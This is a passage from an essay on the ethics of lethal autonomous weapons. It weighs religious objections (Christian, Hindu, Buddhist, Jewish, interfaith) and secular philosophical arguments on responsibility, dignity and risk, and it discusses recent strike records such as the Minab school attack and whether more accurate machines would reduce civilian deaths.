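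One episode in the epic bears more directly on the munition. Near the end of the war, the warrior Ashvatthama releases a divine weapon that could burn up the world, and Arjuna releases another to stop it. Two sages ask both men to withdraw their weapons. Arjuna has the self-discipline to do so, but Ashvatthama lacks it and turns his weapon against the unborn children of Arjuna's family. Krishna condemns him to wander the earth for three thousand years. In this story, as in the rule about the pitfall, a man is at fault for releasing something he cannot call back. In The Hindu's *The AI battlefield*, an Indian diplomat who had chaired the UN expert group compares Krishna's own weapon, a discus, to a lethal autonomous weapon.

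Hindu leaders have said little about autonomous weapons. In October 2026 Brahmavihari Swami, a senior monk of the Hindu organisation BAPS, argued that intelligence without moral judgement and compassion is not enough, and warned against handing too much thinking to AI (NDTV's *Hundred Million Buddhas In One Heart Better Than Millions Of Einsteins*). He mentioned war only in passing and did not discuss weapons. Balkaran and Dorn describe a deep tension in Hindu thought between the duties of worldly life, which include fighting, and the ideal of non-violence (ahimsa). A Hindu could base an objection on either, but nobody seems to have worked one out in detail.

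### What the interfaith signatories share

In 2015 the World Council of Churches asked religious leaders to sign a declaration issued by the Dutch peace group PAX and the Catholic peace movement Pax Christi International. The text, in Brot für die Welt's *Interfaith Declaration in Support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, never mentions God. It calls robotic warfare "an affront to human dignity and to the sacredness of life". It objects that the weapons will be unable to distinguish properly between combatants and civilians, that a robot feels no guilt and cannot be imprisoned, and that leaders will find it easier to go to war if their own soldiers are not at risk.

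Most signatories of PAX's *Interfaith Declaration in support of a Ban on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2015) are Christians, including the South African archbishop Desmond Tutu and an official of the Russian Orthodox Church, though the Russian government later opposed formal negotiations. The others include a Theravada monk, a Zen group from New Zealand, a rabbi from The Hague and the head of a Muslim foundation in London, but no clearly Hindu organisation.

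Later statements use similar reasons. In a joint statement, the World Council of Churches (2021), Soka Gakkai and a branch of Pax Christi call the surrender of life-and-death decisions to robots "a serious abdication of human responsibility". They add that AI cannot match the human capacity for empathy, friendship, mercy and solidarity. Soka Gakkai International's *Joint Interfaith Statement on Killer Robots* (2021) names the endorsers, including the Buddhist Council of New York, the Muslim Peace Fellowship and the World Yoga Community. Fifteen organisations endorsed the World Council of Churches' *Statement of the Inter-faith Group of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots* (2023). They appeal to the "inestimable worth of human life" and to a conviction that machines will never have human consciousness, and they write that many AI scientists largely agree with this conviction.

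The signatories, then, share the agency argument and a belief in human dignity. They could hardly have agreed on the authority argument, because the Buddhists would have rejected its first premise, that authority over life belongs to God, and the Quakers its second, that some people hold a commission to kill. They probably also mean different things by dignity. For most of the Christians it comes from being made in the image of God, while Soka Gakkai teaches that everyone has the potential to become a Buddha.

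Two claims in these texts are weaker than the rest. The 2023 endorsers based part of their case on what machines will never be, but philosophers and scientists still dispute whether a machine could be conscious. According to the 2015 text, no one could hold the programmer, the manufacturer or the commander legally responsible for crimes an autonomous weapon commits. But Pope Leo insists that people stay responsible, and governments now provisionally agree.

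At an interfaith meeting at the UN in Geneva in 2024, Kolade Fadahunsi, a Methodist minister from Nigeria, reminded the audience of the biblical commandment against killing. He asked, if a machine kills without human control, "who is responsible to carry this sin?" (World Council of Churches). Philosophers had been asking a secular version of his question for nearly twenty years.

### Who can bear the blame?

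*Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on autonomous weapons, lists accountability gaps and moral qualms about machines taking lives among the field's main issues. Leveringhaus (2022) surveys three ethical arguments, based on responsibility, dignity, and the loss of human agency. All three are secular and mainly deontological.

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow made the argument about responsibility famous in *Killer Robots* (2007). He starts from the principle that a war can be fought justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. He then imagines a highly autonomous weapon that does something that would be a war crime if a soldier did it, and asks who is to blame. The programmer may have warned that the system could make choices she did not foresee. The commanding officer gave no order that determined the target. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can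 punish it. Sparrow concludes that using such a weapon is wrong. He compares it to using child soldiers, who have enough autonomy to act outside their officers' control but not enough to bear full responsibility.

This case differs from the orchard case, where we assumed that the man really was an enemy fighter. Sparrow's argument concerns wrongful deaths, so there would be no responsibility gap if a commander's munition never killed the wrong person, although Sparrow could object that the commander had no right to take that risk.

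Robillard answers that people are to blame for any harm they should have foreseen, and that the remaining deaths are accidents. The philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller make a related reply in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016). They compare autonomous weapons to bridges, which engineers build to a standard that leaves a small risk of collapse. If a bridge built to that standard falls, there may be nobody to blame, but people still use bridges. Simpson and Müller think the important question is whether the weapons distribute the risks of war fairly, and that some would.

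Simpson and Müller's reply works better for people who gain from the risk. Someone who drives over a bridge every day benefits from the engineers' standard, but a farmer near the orchard gains nothing from the standard an enemy army has chosen for its munitions. He might still be better off than under a barrage, as Simpson and Müller could point out. Sparrow's responsibility gap would matter less to Fadahunsi than it does to a court, because a believer can hold that God knows exactly how the guilt is divided between the programmer and the commander, even when no human judge could work it out.

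### A human judgement for every death

Peter Asaro, a philosopher of technology, argued in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012) that the law already requires human judgement. Soldiers must tell combatants from civilians, weigh military gain against civilian harm, and use force only when necessary. Asaro thinks these rules presuppose a person who interprets them. He adds that everyone has a right to life and to due process, which others may override only under limited conditions. He concludes that there is a duty not to give a machine the authority to start using lethal force unless a person has judged, in each case, that the killing is legitimate.

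Asaro's argument is a secular counterpart to the authority argument. He also holds that people may kill only under certain conditions, and that those conditions do not let them hand the decision to a machine, but he bases this on human rights rather than God's dominion. His argument therefore has the same problem with artillery, because it depends on whether "each case" means each attack or each person killed.

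The legal side of his argument is also open to challenge. The military lawyers Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher argued in 2013 that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves, and that the lawfulness of an attack depends on the weapon and the circumstances. When states drafted the Geneva Conventions, they assumed that human beings would apply the rules because nobody else could. That does not prove they meant to forbid machines from doing so, just as an old law that requires a clerk to copy a deed may not forbid a photocopier. Human soldiers also do not ordinarily give enemy fighters due process before shooting them.

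The South African lawyer Christof Heyns gave dignity a larger role. In 2013, as the UN's expert on extrajudicial executions, he asked states to suspend work on lethal autonomous robots. He worried that a machine, which has no morality and cannot die, would hold the power of life and death over people. He later argued that such a weapon treats its human targets as objects. It would reduce the man in the orchard to ones and zeros. When it fired, nobody would be considering whether there was an alternative to killing him, and he could not appeal to his killer's humanity.

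Dieter Birnbacher, a German philosopher, doubted that this fault is unique to autonomous weapons. In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016) he warned against stretching the idea of dignity to cover anything people find repugnant. It makes little difference to the person under attack whether a pilot fired the missile. A crewed bomber can also terrorise a village, and the villagers cannot plead with the crew.

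Heyns has an answer to the point about the victim's experience. A man who secretly films his lodger in the bath violates her dignity even if she never finds out, so an act can be degrading without feeling any different to the victim. But a hidden sniper also gives his victim no chance to appeal for mercy. Heyns would have to say that the sniper's ability to relent is what matters, whether or not the victim could ask him to.

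Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist who opposes autonomous weapons, reviewed the dispute in *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019). She concluded that the weapons offend against dignity in several senses, but that other weapons and technologies do too. Because "dignity" is so ambiguous, she advised campaigners to combine it with other objections, such as the weapons' inability to follow the laws of war and the risk that they will make war more likely. Her advice also applies to the interfaith statements, which often oppose the weapons mainly on grounds of dignity.

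### Right reasons and respect

In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser gave two arguments. The first is that moral judgement cannot be reduced to a list of rules, so nobody can program it into a machine. Pope Leo made a similar point when he said that moral judgement is more than calculation. The 2015 argument is less decisive now, because today's AI systems learn from examples and do not simply follow rules that a programmer wrote. Even so, a system that imitates good judgements may still not be making any.

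Their second argument does not depend on how the software works. Suppose a man volunteers for a just war because he enjoys killing. He follows every order and kills only lawful targets. Most people would still think something was wrong with his killings, and would rather send a soldier who fought for the right reasons. An autonomous weapon can't act for the right reasons either, because it does not act for reasons at all. The argument resembles Aquinas's requirement of right intention, but leaves out his belief that God will judge the intention.

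The comparison is not exact, because the volunteer's killings seem wrong on account of his bad motive, and the munition has no motive. An arrow has no motive either, and people judge the archer's motive instead. The commander may have launched the munition for excellent reasons. Purves and his colleagues need to show that her reasons for the launch are not also reasons for killing the particular man it kills, which again depends on whether a general decision can cover a particular death. They also accept that their objection could be outweighed if the machines behaved much better than soldiers, so it does not support an absolute ban.

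Sparrow returned to the subject in *Robots and Respect* (2016). He granted that the case for autonomous targeting, at least in some restricted settings, was stronger than critics had admitted. But he thought that soldiers owe their enemies respect as human beings, even while trying to kill them. He drew on the American philosopher Thomas Nagel, who had argued in 1972 that hostility towards a person must be something one could justify to that person. Sparrow argued that sending a robot to kill people fails to show this respect.

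Sparrow acknowledged that the argument is strongest if the robot itself does the killing, because then nobody has any relationship with the person who dies. If the commander is killing by means of the robot, whether using it is disrespectful depends largely on convention. Conventions can matter morally. Soldiers who mutilate an enemy's corpse do not hurt him, but they insult him because of what the act means to everybody involved. Sparrow thought the widespread revulsion at killer robots was enough to justify a ban. A critic can reply that conventions change. Many people once thought it dishonourable to shoot from hiding, but people got used to snipers. If they get used to autonomous weapons too, Sparrow's reason for the ban will fade.

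Sparrow's dilemma is nearly the same as Robillard's, and believers face it when they say that a machine has usurped God's authority. That argument works only if the machine is the killer, which conflicts with the claim that it is only a tool, and leaving God out does not remove the conflict.

Leveringhaus's third topic, the loss of human agency, avoids the difficulty more successfully. In a 2016 book, he argued that a soldier who may lawfully shoot can still decide not to, out of pity or for some other reason, and that this freedom is worth keeping. His argument doesn't depend on whether the munition is an agent. It also fits what Ikeda said about holding back and what Muslim jurists said about safe conduct. However, many soldiers do not use this freedom to spare people, and some use it to shoot people they should have spared.

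### The arguments compared

| Argument | What makes the act wrong | Who is wronged | Would a better machine help? | Whom it can persuade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority argument | Someone dies outside the terms God set | God and the person killed | Only if God commissioned it | Believers who think God lets some people kill |
| Agency argument | Nobody fit to decide on this death has done so | The person killed | Only if it had a conscience and could answer for the death | Believers and unbelievers |
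| Theravada account of killing | The killer's intention comes from hate and delusion | The person killed; the killer also harms herself | No, because the fault is in her mind | People who accept karma |
| Sparrow (2007) | Nobody can fairly take the blame for a wrongful death | Wrongly killed people and their families | Yes, by making such deaths rarer | People who think war requires accountability |
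| Asaro | No human judged the killing legitimate | The person killed | No | States that accept human rights law |
| Heyns | The weapon treats a person as an object | The person killed | Probably not | People who accept a strong idea of dignity |
| Purves, Jenkins and Strawser | Nobody kills for the right reasons | Hard to say | Only if it could act for reasons | People who think motives matter in war |
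| Sparrow (2016) | The killing shows no respect for an enemy's humanity | The enemy | No, but a change in convention might | People who share the convention |

Greater accuracy alone would do much to answer only one of these objections, Sparrow's 2007 argument. Under the others, a machine would have to become something close to a person, or would still be unacceptable.

The authority argument also has an advantage over most of its secular rivals. Arguments that rest on a wrong to the person killed are harder to defend if he would not mind. A soldier might prefer to face a precise machine rather than a frightened teenager, and might even say so before the battle. Heyns could answer that nobody can sign away his dignity, but many philosophers would dispute that. A believer can answer more simply that the soldier's life was never his to dispose of, though this answer works only for people who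 share her faith.

### Should a law rest on a religious reason?

If a ban stops the commander from using the munition, she may have to send eight soldiers into the farmland, and some of them may die. An atheist among them could fairly ask for a reason for the ban that does not depend on Genesis.

The American philosopher John Rawls thought that when citizens settle basic questions of justice, they owe one another reasons that people of any faith or none could reasonably accept. In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (1997), he let people bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, on the condition, known as the proviso, that someone in due course offers proper political reasons for the same conclusion. A bishop may argue that God alone is Lord of life, as long as someone also defends the ban on machines deciding who lives or dies on grounds such as accountability or equal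 rights.

Religious objectors already mostly make arguments that don't depend on God. Payne reported that the Holy See's working paper for the weapons conference argued from conscience and responsibility. Owuamanam presents the pope's encyclical to humanitarian workers as "not a document for Catholics alone". Secular campaigners also draw on religious appeals. Human Rights Watch, which noted in May that 130 states supported a binding treaty, quoted Pope Leo's appeal to human dignity and the sanctity of life.

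Campaigners also have a practical reason to welcome religious speakers. After scientists and Catholic leaders issued a declaration on AI in Rome in July 2026, the physicist and Nobel laureate Brian Schmidt said that he might reach a million people, but "the Pope can reach 2 billion" (Religion Watch's *On/File*). Pope Francis had similar reach in mind in 2024, when he asked leaders of the world's religions, meeting in Hiroshima, to push together for a ban (USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development*).

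The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas worried that Rawls asked too much of believers who cannot put their convictions into secular terms. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006) he proposed that citizens may argue in purely religious language in churches, newspapers and public meetings, but that only secular reasons should count in parliaments, courts and government offices. Religious arguments therefore have to be translated into secular ones, and he thought unbelievers should help, because religious traditions may hold insights they lack. His favourite example was the belief that God made people in his image, which secular thinkers translated into the idea that everyone has equal dignity.

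The Holy See fits oddly into this scheme, because it attends the weapons conference as a state but speaks for a church. It solves the problem by translating its religious arguments into secular terms before it arrives. The translation leaves something out. Habermas himself said in a 2001 speech that when sin became mere guilt under human law, "something was lost". Fadahunsi's question shows what that might be. If a court finds nobody guilty of a wrongful death, the secular inquiry is over, but a Methodist can still think that someone bears a sin and ask the commander to repent of it.

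The authority argument is harder to put in secular terms than the argument from the image of God. Asaro's version comes closest. It keeps the idea that people may kill only on terms that forbid passing the decision to a machine, but bases those terms on human rights. States write human rights treaties and can withdraw from most of them, which they could not do with an arrangement with God.

Nicholas Wolterstorff, an American Protestant philosopher, rejected the demand for secular reasons. In *Religion in the Public Square* (1997), a debate with the philosopher Robert Audi, he pointed out that many believers feel obliged to base their decisions about justice on their religious convictions. He argued that a rule telling them to argue from something else treats them unfairly. He also denied that secular reasons are common ground. The disagreement between Heyns and Birnbacher supports this point,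 since both argued in secular terms but differed on what dignity forbids. Wolterstorff did ask citizens to argue civilly, respect the constitution and aim at justice for everyone, not just their own interests.

A defender of Rawls can answer that a public reason only has to be one that other people can assess, even if they reject it. The atheist soldier can assess the claim that nobody would be accountable for a wrongful death, though he may find it unconvincing, but he would have to treat Genesis as an authority before he could assess the claim that Genesis 9:6 permits only human beings to shed blood. Wolterstorff would reply that the soldier has a vote like everybody else, and that majorities in democracies regularly outvote people on premises those people reject.

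All three philosophers were writing mainly about citizens of one democracy. A treaty is different because governments can sign the same text for different reasons. When UNESCO brought thinkers together to discuss human rights in the 1940s, the French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain reported that they agreed on the rights "on condition that no one asks us why". Iran, Sweden and the Holy See could likewise ratify a ban without agreeing on the reasons for it.

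The disagreement between Rawls and Wolterstorff would become urgent only if religious reasons supported a ban and secular reasons did not. Engineers might one day build a machine that most unbelievers accepted as a competent and accountable judge. The agency argument would then no longer persuade them, and only the authority argument would remain. A legislature that still banned the machine would be asking soldiers to risk their lives for a theological reason. Rawls's proviso would rule out such a ban, but Wolterstorff would let believers vote for it.

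## What if machines would kill fewer innocent people?

So far we have mostly assumed that the man in the orchard really was an enemy fighter, but in actual wars soldiers often kill the wrong people. If the commander's munition would kill fewer farmers than a patrol of frightened soldiers, more farmers would die if it were banned. For a consequentialist, that is a strong reason to allow the munition. A religious objector has to explain why that reason isn't enough, or show that the munition would not save anyone.

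### Robots that need not be afraid

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin made the best-known case for autonomous weapons. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), he claims that robots, even if imperfect, can obey the laws of war better than human soldiers do, and that fewer civilians would die as a result.

His first reason is that an army can accept losing a robot more easily than losing a soldier. Suppose a car speeds towards a checkpoint. A soldier who waits to find out whether the driver is a bomber or just a man in a hurry may be killed, so he may shoot too soon. A robot could let the car come closer. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Robotic Weapons Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* makes the same point, that such machines can "truly assume risk on behalf of the noncombatant".

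Arkin adds that engineers can build robots that don't feel anger or panic, and that robots can combine information from many sensors faster than a person can. People under stress also tend to fit new information to what they already expect. Arkin thinks this may be part of why the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army's Surgeon General. About 10 per cent said they had mistreated noncombatants, and 17 per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. Forty-five per cent of soldiers and 60 per cent of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person.

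These answers are alarming, but they support only half of Arkin's case. The survey defined "mistreating" as hitting or kicking someone, or damaging property without need, so it does not measure how often soldiers killed civilians unlawfully. It also could not show that a robot would do better. Arkin admits that it is "too early to tell" whether his project will succeed, and he lists getting software to distinguish combatants from civilians among its unsolved problems.

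He also lists motives that lead people to kill civilians, including revenge, plunder and the wish to wipe out a people, and observes that artificial intelligence has none of them. But a ruler who has these motives can still order a machine to kill civilians.

Some critics reply that machines will never comply with the laws of war because they lack human understanding and compassion. *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges this claim and other objections based on the weapon not being human. A soldier's compassion protects a farmer only if the soldier acts on it, and a machine that didn't fire would protect the farmer just as well, even without compassion.

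### Sparing one's own soldiers

Before Bradley Strawser helped write the argument that machines cannot kill for the right reasons, he defended remotely piloted drones. His *Moral Predators* (2010) argues that if you order someone to do something good, you must not expose them to a deadly risk that the task does not require. For example, an officer who has a robot that can defuse a bomb should not send a sergeant to do it by hand. Strawser saw drones as one more step in "a long historical trajectory of removing a warrior ever farther from his foe" (quoted in 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes*, 2014).

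In the farmland case, the principle requires the commander to keep her eight soldiers at home if the munition would do the job just as well. It gives her no reason to replace a remote drone pilot, who may be sitting in Nevada in no physical danger.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) extends the argument to pilots, who can suffer psychological harm and can become guilty of wrongful killing, which is also bad for them. It therefore argues that a state must use autonomous weapons once they match the average performance of weapons with a human in the loop. It points out that young adults carry much of the moral burden of their country's wars.

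The point about psychological harm is strong, since a pilot may be tormented for life by a killing for which nobody could blame her. The point about guilt is more doubtful, because guilt can do good. A pilot who fears doing wrong may check the picture again before she fires. A Buddhist like Ikeda or an Orthodox Christian who remembers Basil's rule would also think that somebody ought to be troubled by a killing.

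Strawser's principle applies only if other things are equal. If the munition kills more farmers than the patrol would, they aren't.

### What risk may an army impose on strangers?

Arkin would compare the lives autonomous weapons save with the lives they take. Simpson and Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, think this is the wrong way to defend these weapons, because a policy can save lives overall while treating some people unfairly.

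In an example from the philosopher James Lenman, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, so about 40 will die. One policy halves the risk for everyone, and 20 die. A second policy almost removes the risk for 19 million people but raises it to 1 in 100,000 for the remaining million. Eleven people die under the second policy, but ten of them are among the million it put in greater danger to benefit everyone else. Most people who reject choosing a policy just by adding up the deaths prefer the first one.

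Simpson and Müller respond to the objection that an army that replaces its soldiers with machines protects its own troops by putting foreign villagers at risk. They answer that the soldiers already put the villagers in danger. They compare the machine to a dam above a valley that often floods. The dam might burst, which is a new risk, but the people in the valley are still better off if they are less likely to drown than before.

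So they set two conditions. The danger to civilians from a force that includes the machines must be lower than from an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows. An army may not protect its soldiers by making things worse for civilians, even if total deaths fall. If both hold, some wrongful deaths may still occur without anyone being to blame, perhaps one civilian for every hundred combatants attacked. In *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, Müller is more optimistic and predicts that the weapons would probably reduce human suffering overall.

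This answers the farmer near the orchard better than any appeal to totals, because it gives him a reason of his own to accept the machine. But it depends on measuring and comparing two levels of risk.

### What the record shows

In the early figures, people were more accurate than machines. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, on Maven, the American military's software for recognising objects in images. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. These figures describe an old version of the software, and they measured recognition rather than wrongful deaths.

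In the same report, a Ukrainian drone maker says that automatic targeting catches fewer than half of its targets because the enemy camouflages them. Such misses are errors, but they don't kill civilians. Simpson and Müller had expected software to reliably tell armoured vehicles from ordinary ones by their heat and shape within about ten years, though they foresaw camouflage.

Wrongful deaths are much harder to trace to software. In February 2024 an American air strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres from the car it hit. The military later accepted that it had killed him by mistake. A senior official had said at the time that machine learning helped identify the targets of that night's strikes. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026), an investigation with The Independent, examined AI's role.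 A military spokesperson first said there was no sign that anyone had used AI, then that the military had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among those the official had described. Airwars has read hundreds of American reviews of civilian deaths and found that they do not examine the technology used to choose targets.

The worst recent case is the attack on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026. Two American Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials who took part in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation blamed old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and too much reliance on AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

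The school stood on land that once belonged to a military compound. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not linked to the main targeting database, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026). Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that some staff expected Palantir's targeting program, the Maven Smart System, to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data and that no evidence shows its software was at fault.

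Accounts differ on the software's role in the Minab school strike. Just Security reported that officials in the preliminary inquiry thought an AI-assisted system was unlikely to have caused the error. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* doubts that anyone can separate human error from systems that shape what the humans see. In late October, EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) described AI's role as still unresolved.

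Nobody used an autonomous weapon at Minab, so the attack does not show that such weapons kill more civilians. The missiles flew to a fixed building, and the military says that people make the final decision about its targets. If anything, the attack is evidence that human decisions are not a reliable safeguard, since the people in charge did not stop it. An admirer of Arkin might say that better software would have spotted the playground, while a critic might say that the staff would have looked for it themselves if they hadn't trusted the software.

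Campaigners draw firmer conclusions than these cases allow. The ICRC says that today's most technologically advanced wars have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation", not better outcomes for civilians. That is a good reason to distrust promises of precision, but it doesn't show how many civilians would have died if the same armies had used older weapons. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argues that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants because they miss subtle signs of what people intend. This prediction is plausible, but it could prove wrong if the machines improve.

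A fair test would compare people and machines on the same kinds of target, in the same conditions and with the same information, then count how many people each wrongly killed. No such comparison appears to be public. Even a good one would apply only to limited cases, because a system is reliable only for a particular task and user, as *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* argues. A munition that does well against tanks in a desert might do badly against men in an orchard.

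### When easier strikes cancel the gain

Suppose someone ran the test and found, to use invented numbers, that human soldiers wrongly kill 10 people in 100 strikes and machines wrongly kill 6. If the army replaced its soldiers with machines and changed nothing else, it would save four innocent lives for every 100 strikes.

But the army may carry out more than 100 strikes. Machines cost less than patrols and losing one doesn't kill a soldier, so officers may approve attacks they would once have turned down.

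| Machine strikes | Expected wrongful deaths | Compared with 100 human strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 4 fewer |
| 150 | 9 | 1 fewer |
| 167 | 10 | No gain left |
| 200 | 12 | 2 more |

The gain disappears once the number of strikes rises by about two-thirds, because 10 divided by 6 is about 1.67. If a better machine wrongly killed only one person in 100 strikes, the army could carry out 1,000 strikes before the deaths reached 10.

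The example may overstate the machine's advantage because it assumes that the extra strikes are as accurate as the first hundred. An army usually attacks its clearest targets first. If the extra strikes went wrong as often as the human ones, 40 of them would cancel the gain.

A defender can point out that the table leaves out what the strikes achieve. If the second hundred strikes stopped an enemy from shelling the commander's town, they might have saved far more people than they killed, and a consequentialist has to count the people saved too. But she then needs to know whether somebody ought to have ordered the extra strikes, and she can't learn that from the weapon's accuracy.

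Pope Leo makes this kind of claim in his encyclical, warning that AI can "lower the threshold for the use of force". Arkin and Leo could both be right, since a weapon may be safer in each strike and still kill more people over a whole war. Simpson and Müller's first condition covers part of this problem, because it concerns the total danger from a force's operations. The machines would fail to meet it at 200 strikes against the same population. Simpson and Müller treat the risk that such power makes war itself too likely as a separate objection, which they call serious and leave open.

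### Has AI made force easier to use?

Leo's warning could mean that armies strike more readily once they are at war, or that governments go to war more readily. Some evidence supports the first claim. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days of the war, or about 340 a day. Airwars found that the first days of the bombing hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign.

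Software makes such numbers easier to reach. Airwars quotes an American intelligence chief who said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, and that a team of 20 using AI had outperformed the 2,000 people who picked targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Needing fewer people to pick targets removes one practical limit on how many an army attacks.

Still, the figures do not show that the software caused the strikes. The Trump administration had demanded an overwhelming assault and might have ordered one without the software. The weapons were also mostly ordinary ones, and AI helped people choose the targets, so the figures are only indirect evidence about weapons that choose their own targets.

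The evidence for the second claim is even weaker. Counting strikes cannot show whether a government would have stayed at peace if its software had been worse. Researchers would have to compare similar crises in which leaders did and did not have such weapons, but those leaders would also differ in many other ways. For now, the claim rests on a reasonable guess that politicians go to war more easily when they expect fewer of their own soldiers to die. Strawser's principle counts against the critic's argument, because the protection that may tempt politicians also benefits soldiers, and hardly anyone would take away soldiers' body armour to make their government more peaceful.

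A consequentialist can have other reasons to oppose the weapons. Simpson and Müller mention that a government with enough robots may not need its people's consent to fight, and that soldiers could no longer restrain it by refusing to serve in an unjust war. The ICRC expects the weapons to reach armed groups and criminals. The total harm could therefore be large even if one army used them carefully.

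### A prohibition that numbers cannot outweigh

Some religious objectors would not change their minds even if all these fears proved groundless. In Romans 3:8 Paul rejects as slander the charge that he teaches people to do evil so that good may come. The Catholic Church holds that some acts are wrong whatever good they bring. In John 11:50 the high priest Caiaphas argues that it is better for one man to die than for the whole nation to perish, an argument Christians have not usually admired.

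The Tosefta, an early collection of rabbinic teaching, has a harder case (Terumot 7:20). Attackers threaten to kill a whole group of travellers unless they hand over one person to be killed. The travellers must all die rather than hand anyone over, unless the attackers have asked for a particular person. Under this ruling, it is wrong to choose a victim even when refusing means more people will certainly die.

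The absolutist cannot simply apply these texts to the commander. The attackers would kill the travellers, but the commander's own soldiers kill the 10 people in the invented example, so she cannot say that the four extra deaths are somebody else's doing. She also does not mean to kill innocent people by either method. The absolutist has to show that leaving a lethal decision to a machine is itself an evil, even when the machine makes no mistake.

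Torture is a closer comparison. An army that tortured its prisoners might get better information and bomb fewer wrong houses, yet most churches would still forbid it. A consequentialist can reply that torture does something terrible to the prisoner, while an enemy killed by a machine is no worse off than one shot by a soldier. The absolutist then needs the agency argument or an argument from dignity to explain what wrong the machine adds.

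She may also be able to reduce the number of wrongful deaths under her rule, because a soldier can choose the target and have software check the choice. Suppose the software caught half of the 10 mistaken strikes in the invented example. Five people would die wrongly, one fewer than with the machine alone, and a person would still have made every lethal decision. According to Hindustan Times, Palantir built tools after Minab that search the intelligence again for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed. Leo's encyclical does not rule out such software.

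This will not always work. The patrol still has to walk through the farmland, where some of the eight may die, and an enemy who jams the radio can stop a distant operator from approving anything. The checked soldier may also be worse than the machine. In such cases the absolutist has no way to keep her rule with fewer deaths.

### Double effect

Catholic moralists usually state the doctrine of double effect, which grew out of Aquinas's account of self-defence, as four conditions. A person may do something that she knows will cause harm if:

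1. the act is not wrong in itself;
2. she intends only the good effect;
3. the harm is not her means to the good effect;
4. the good is important enough to justify the harm.

The standard military example is a pilot who bombs an arms factory, knowing that some people living next door will die. He does not want them dead, their deaths do nothing to stop the factory, and he is permitted to go ahead if destroying it matters enough.

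The munition raises a slightly different problem, because a farmer it misidentifies as a fighter is the target himself rather than a bystander. Yet the commander wants to kill only fighters, and a farmer's death does nothing for her plan. If she knows the weapon's record, she foresees that about six strikes in a hundred will go wrong, but she doesn't intend any of them to. Soldiers who mistake a hoe for a rifle put their commander in the same position, so the second and third conditions do not distinguish the machine from the soldier.

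The fourth favours whichever weapon does less harm. Michael Walzer, an American political philosopher, made the doctrine stricter in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). He thought soldiers must not only avoid intending civilian deaths but also try to reduce them, and accept some danger to themselves in doing so. By that standard, a commander who had a more accurate machine but sent a less accurate patrol would have to justify that choice to the farmers.

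The result therefore depends on the first condition. An absolutist thinks that handing over the lethal decision is wrong in itself, so for her the other three conditions are irrelevant. Someone like the retired general Clint Hinote, who regards the munition as a tool, thinks the act is an ordinary attack. Double effect cannot settle this dispute, because applying it requires already knowing whether the act is wrong in itself.

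The doctrine is also hard to apply to the 200 strikes in the table. Under it, each act is judged separately, and each strike might be permitted because it has a serious purpose and a small risk of error. A commander could approve them all in good conscience, and there could still be more wrongful deaths than before. To object to the policy, she has to judge it as a single act with its own foreseeable harm.

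### Love of neighbour

Christians who accept the weapon can argue from the commandment to love one's neighbour. Paul Ramsey, an American Methodist, based just war theory on it in *War and the Christian Conscience* (1961). He would have expected the Samaritan in Jesus's parable to use force if he had arrived while the robbers were still beating their victim. Ramsey thought the same love forbids a direct attack on people who are not fighting. On this view, soldiers fight for the sake of innocent people, so they should care how many innocent people they kill.

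Ramsey's argument extends quite easily to autonomous weapons, though he was not writing about them. Jesus tells his followers to treat others as they would want others to treat them (Matthew 7:12). A farmer who had to face one or the other would presumably choose the machine that wrongly kills 6 people over the soldiers who wrongly kill 10. He might want a human being to look at him first, but he would care more about surviving. The Jewish duty to save life can also support using the machine.

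If machines would in fact kill fewer innocent people, the argument for using them is strong, and an absolutist who still objects can seem to put her own moral purity ahead of civilians' lives. She can answer that she owes love to the enemy fighter too, and that leaving his death to a machine is not a loving way to treat him. It is unclear how much more loving it is for a nervous 19-year-old soldier to shoot him, although the soldier might accept his surrender.

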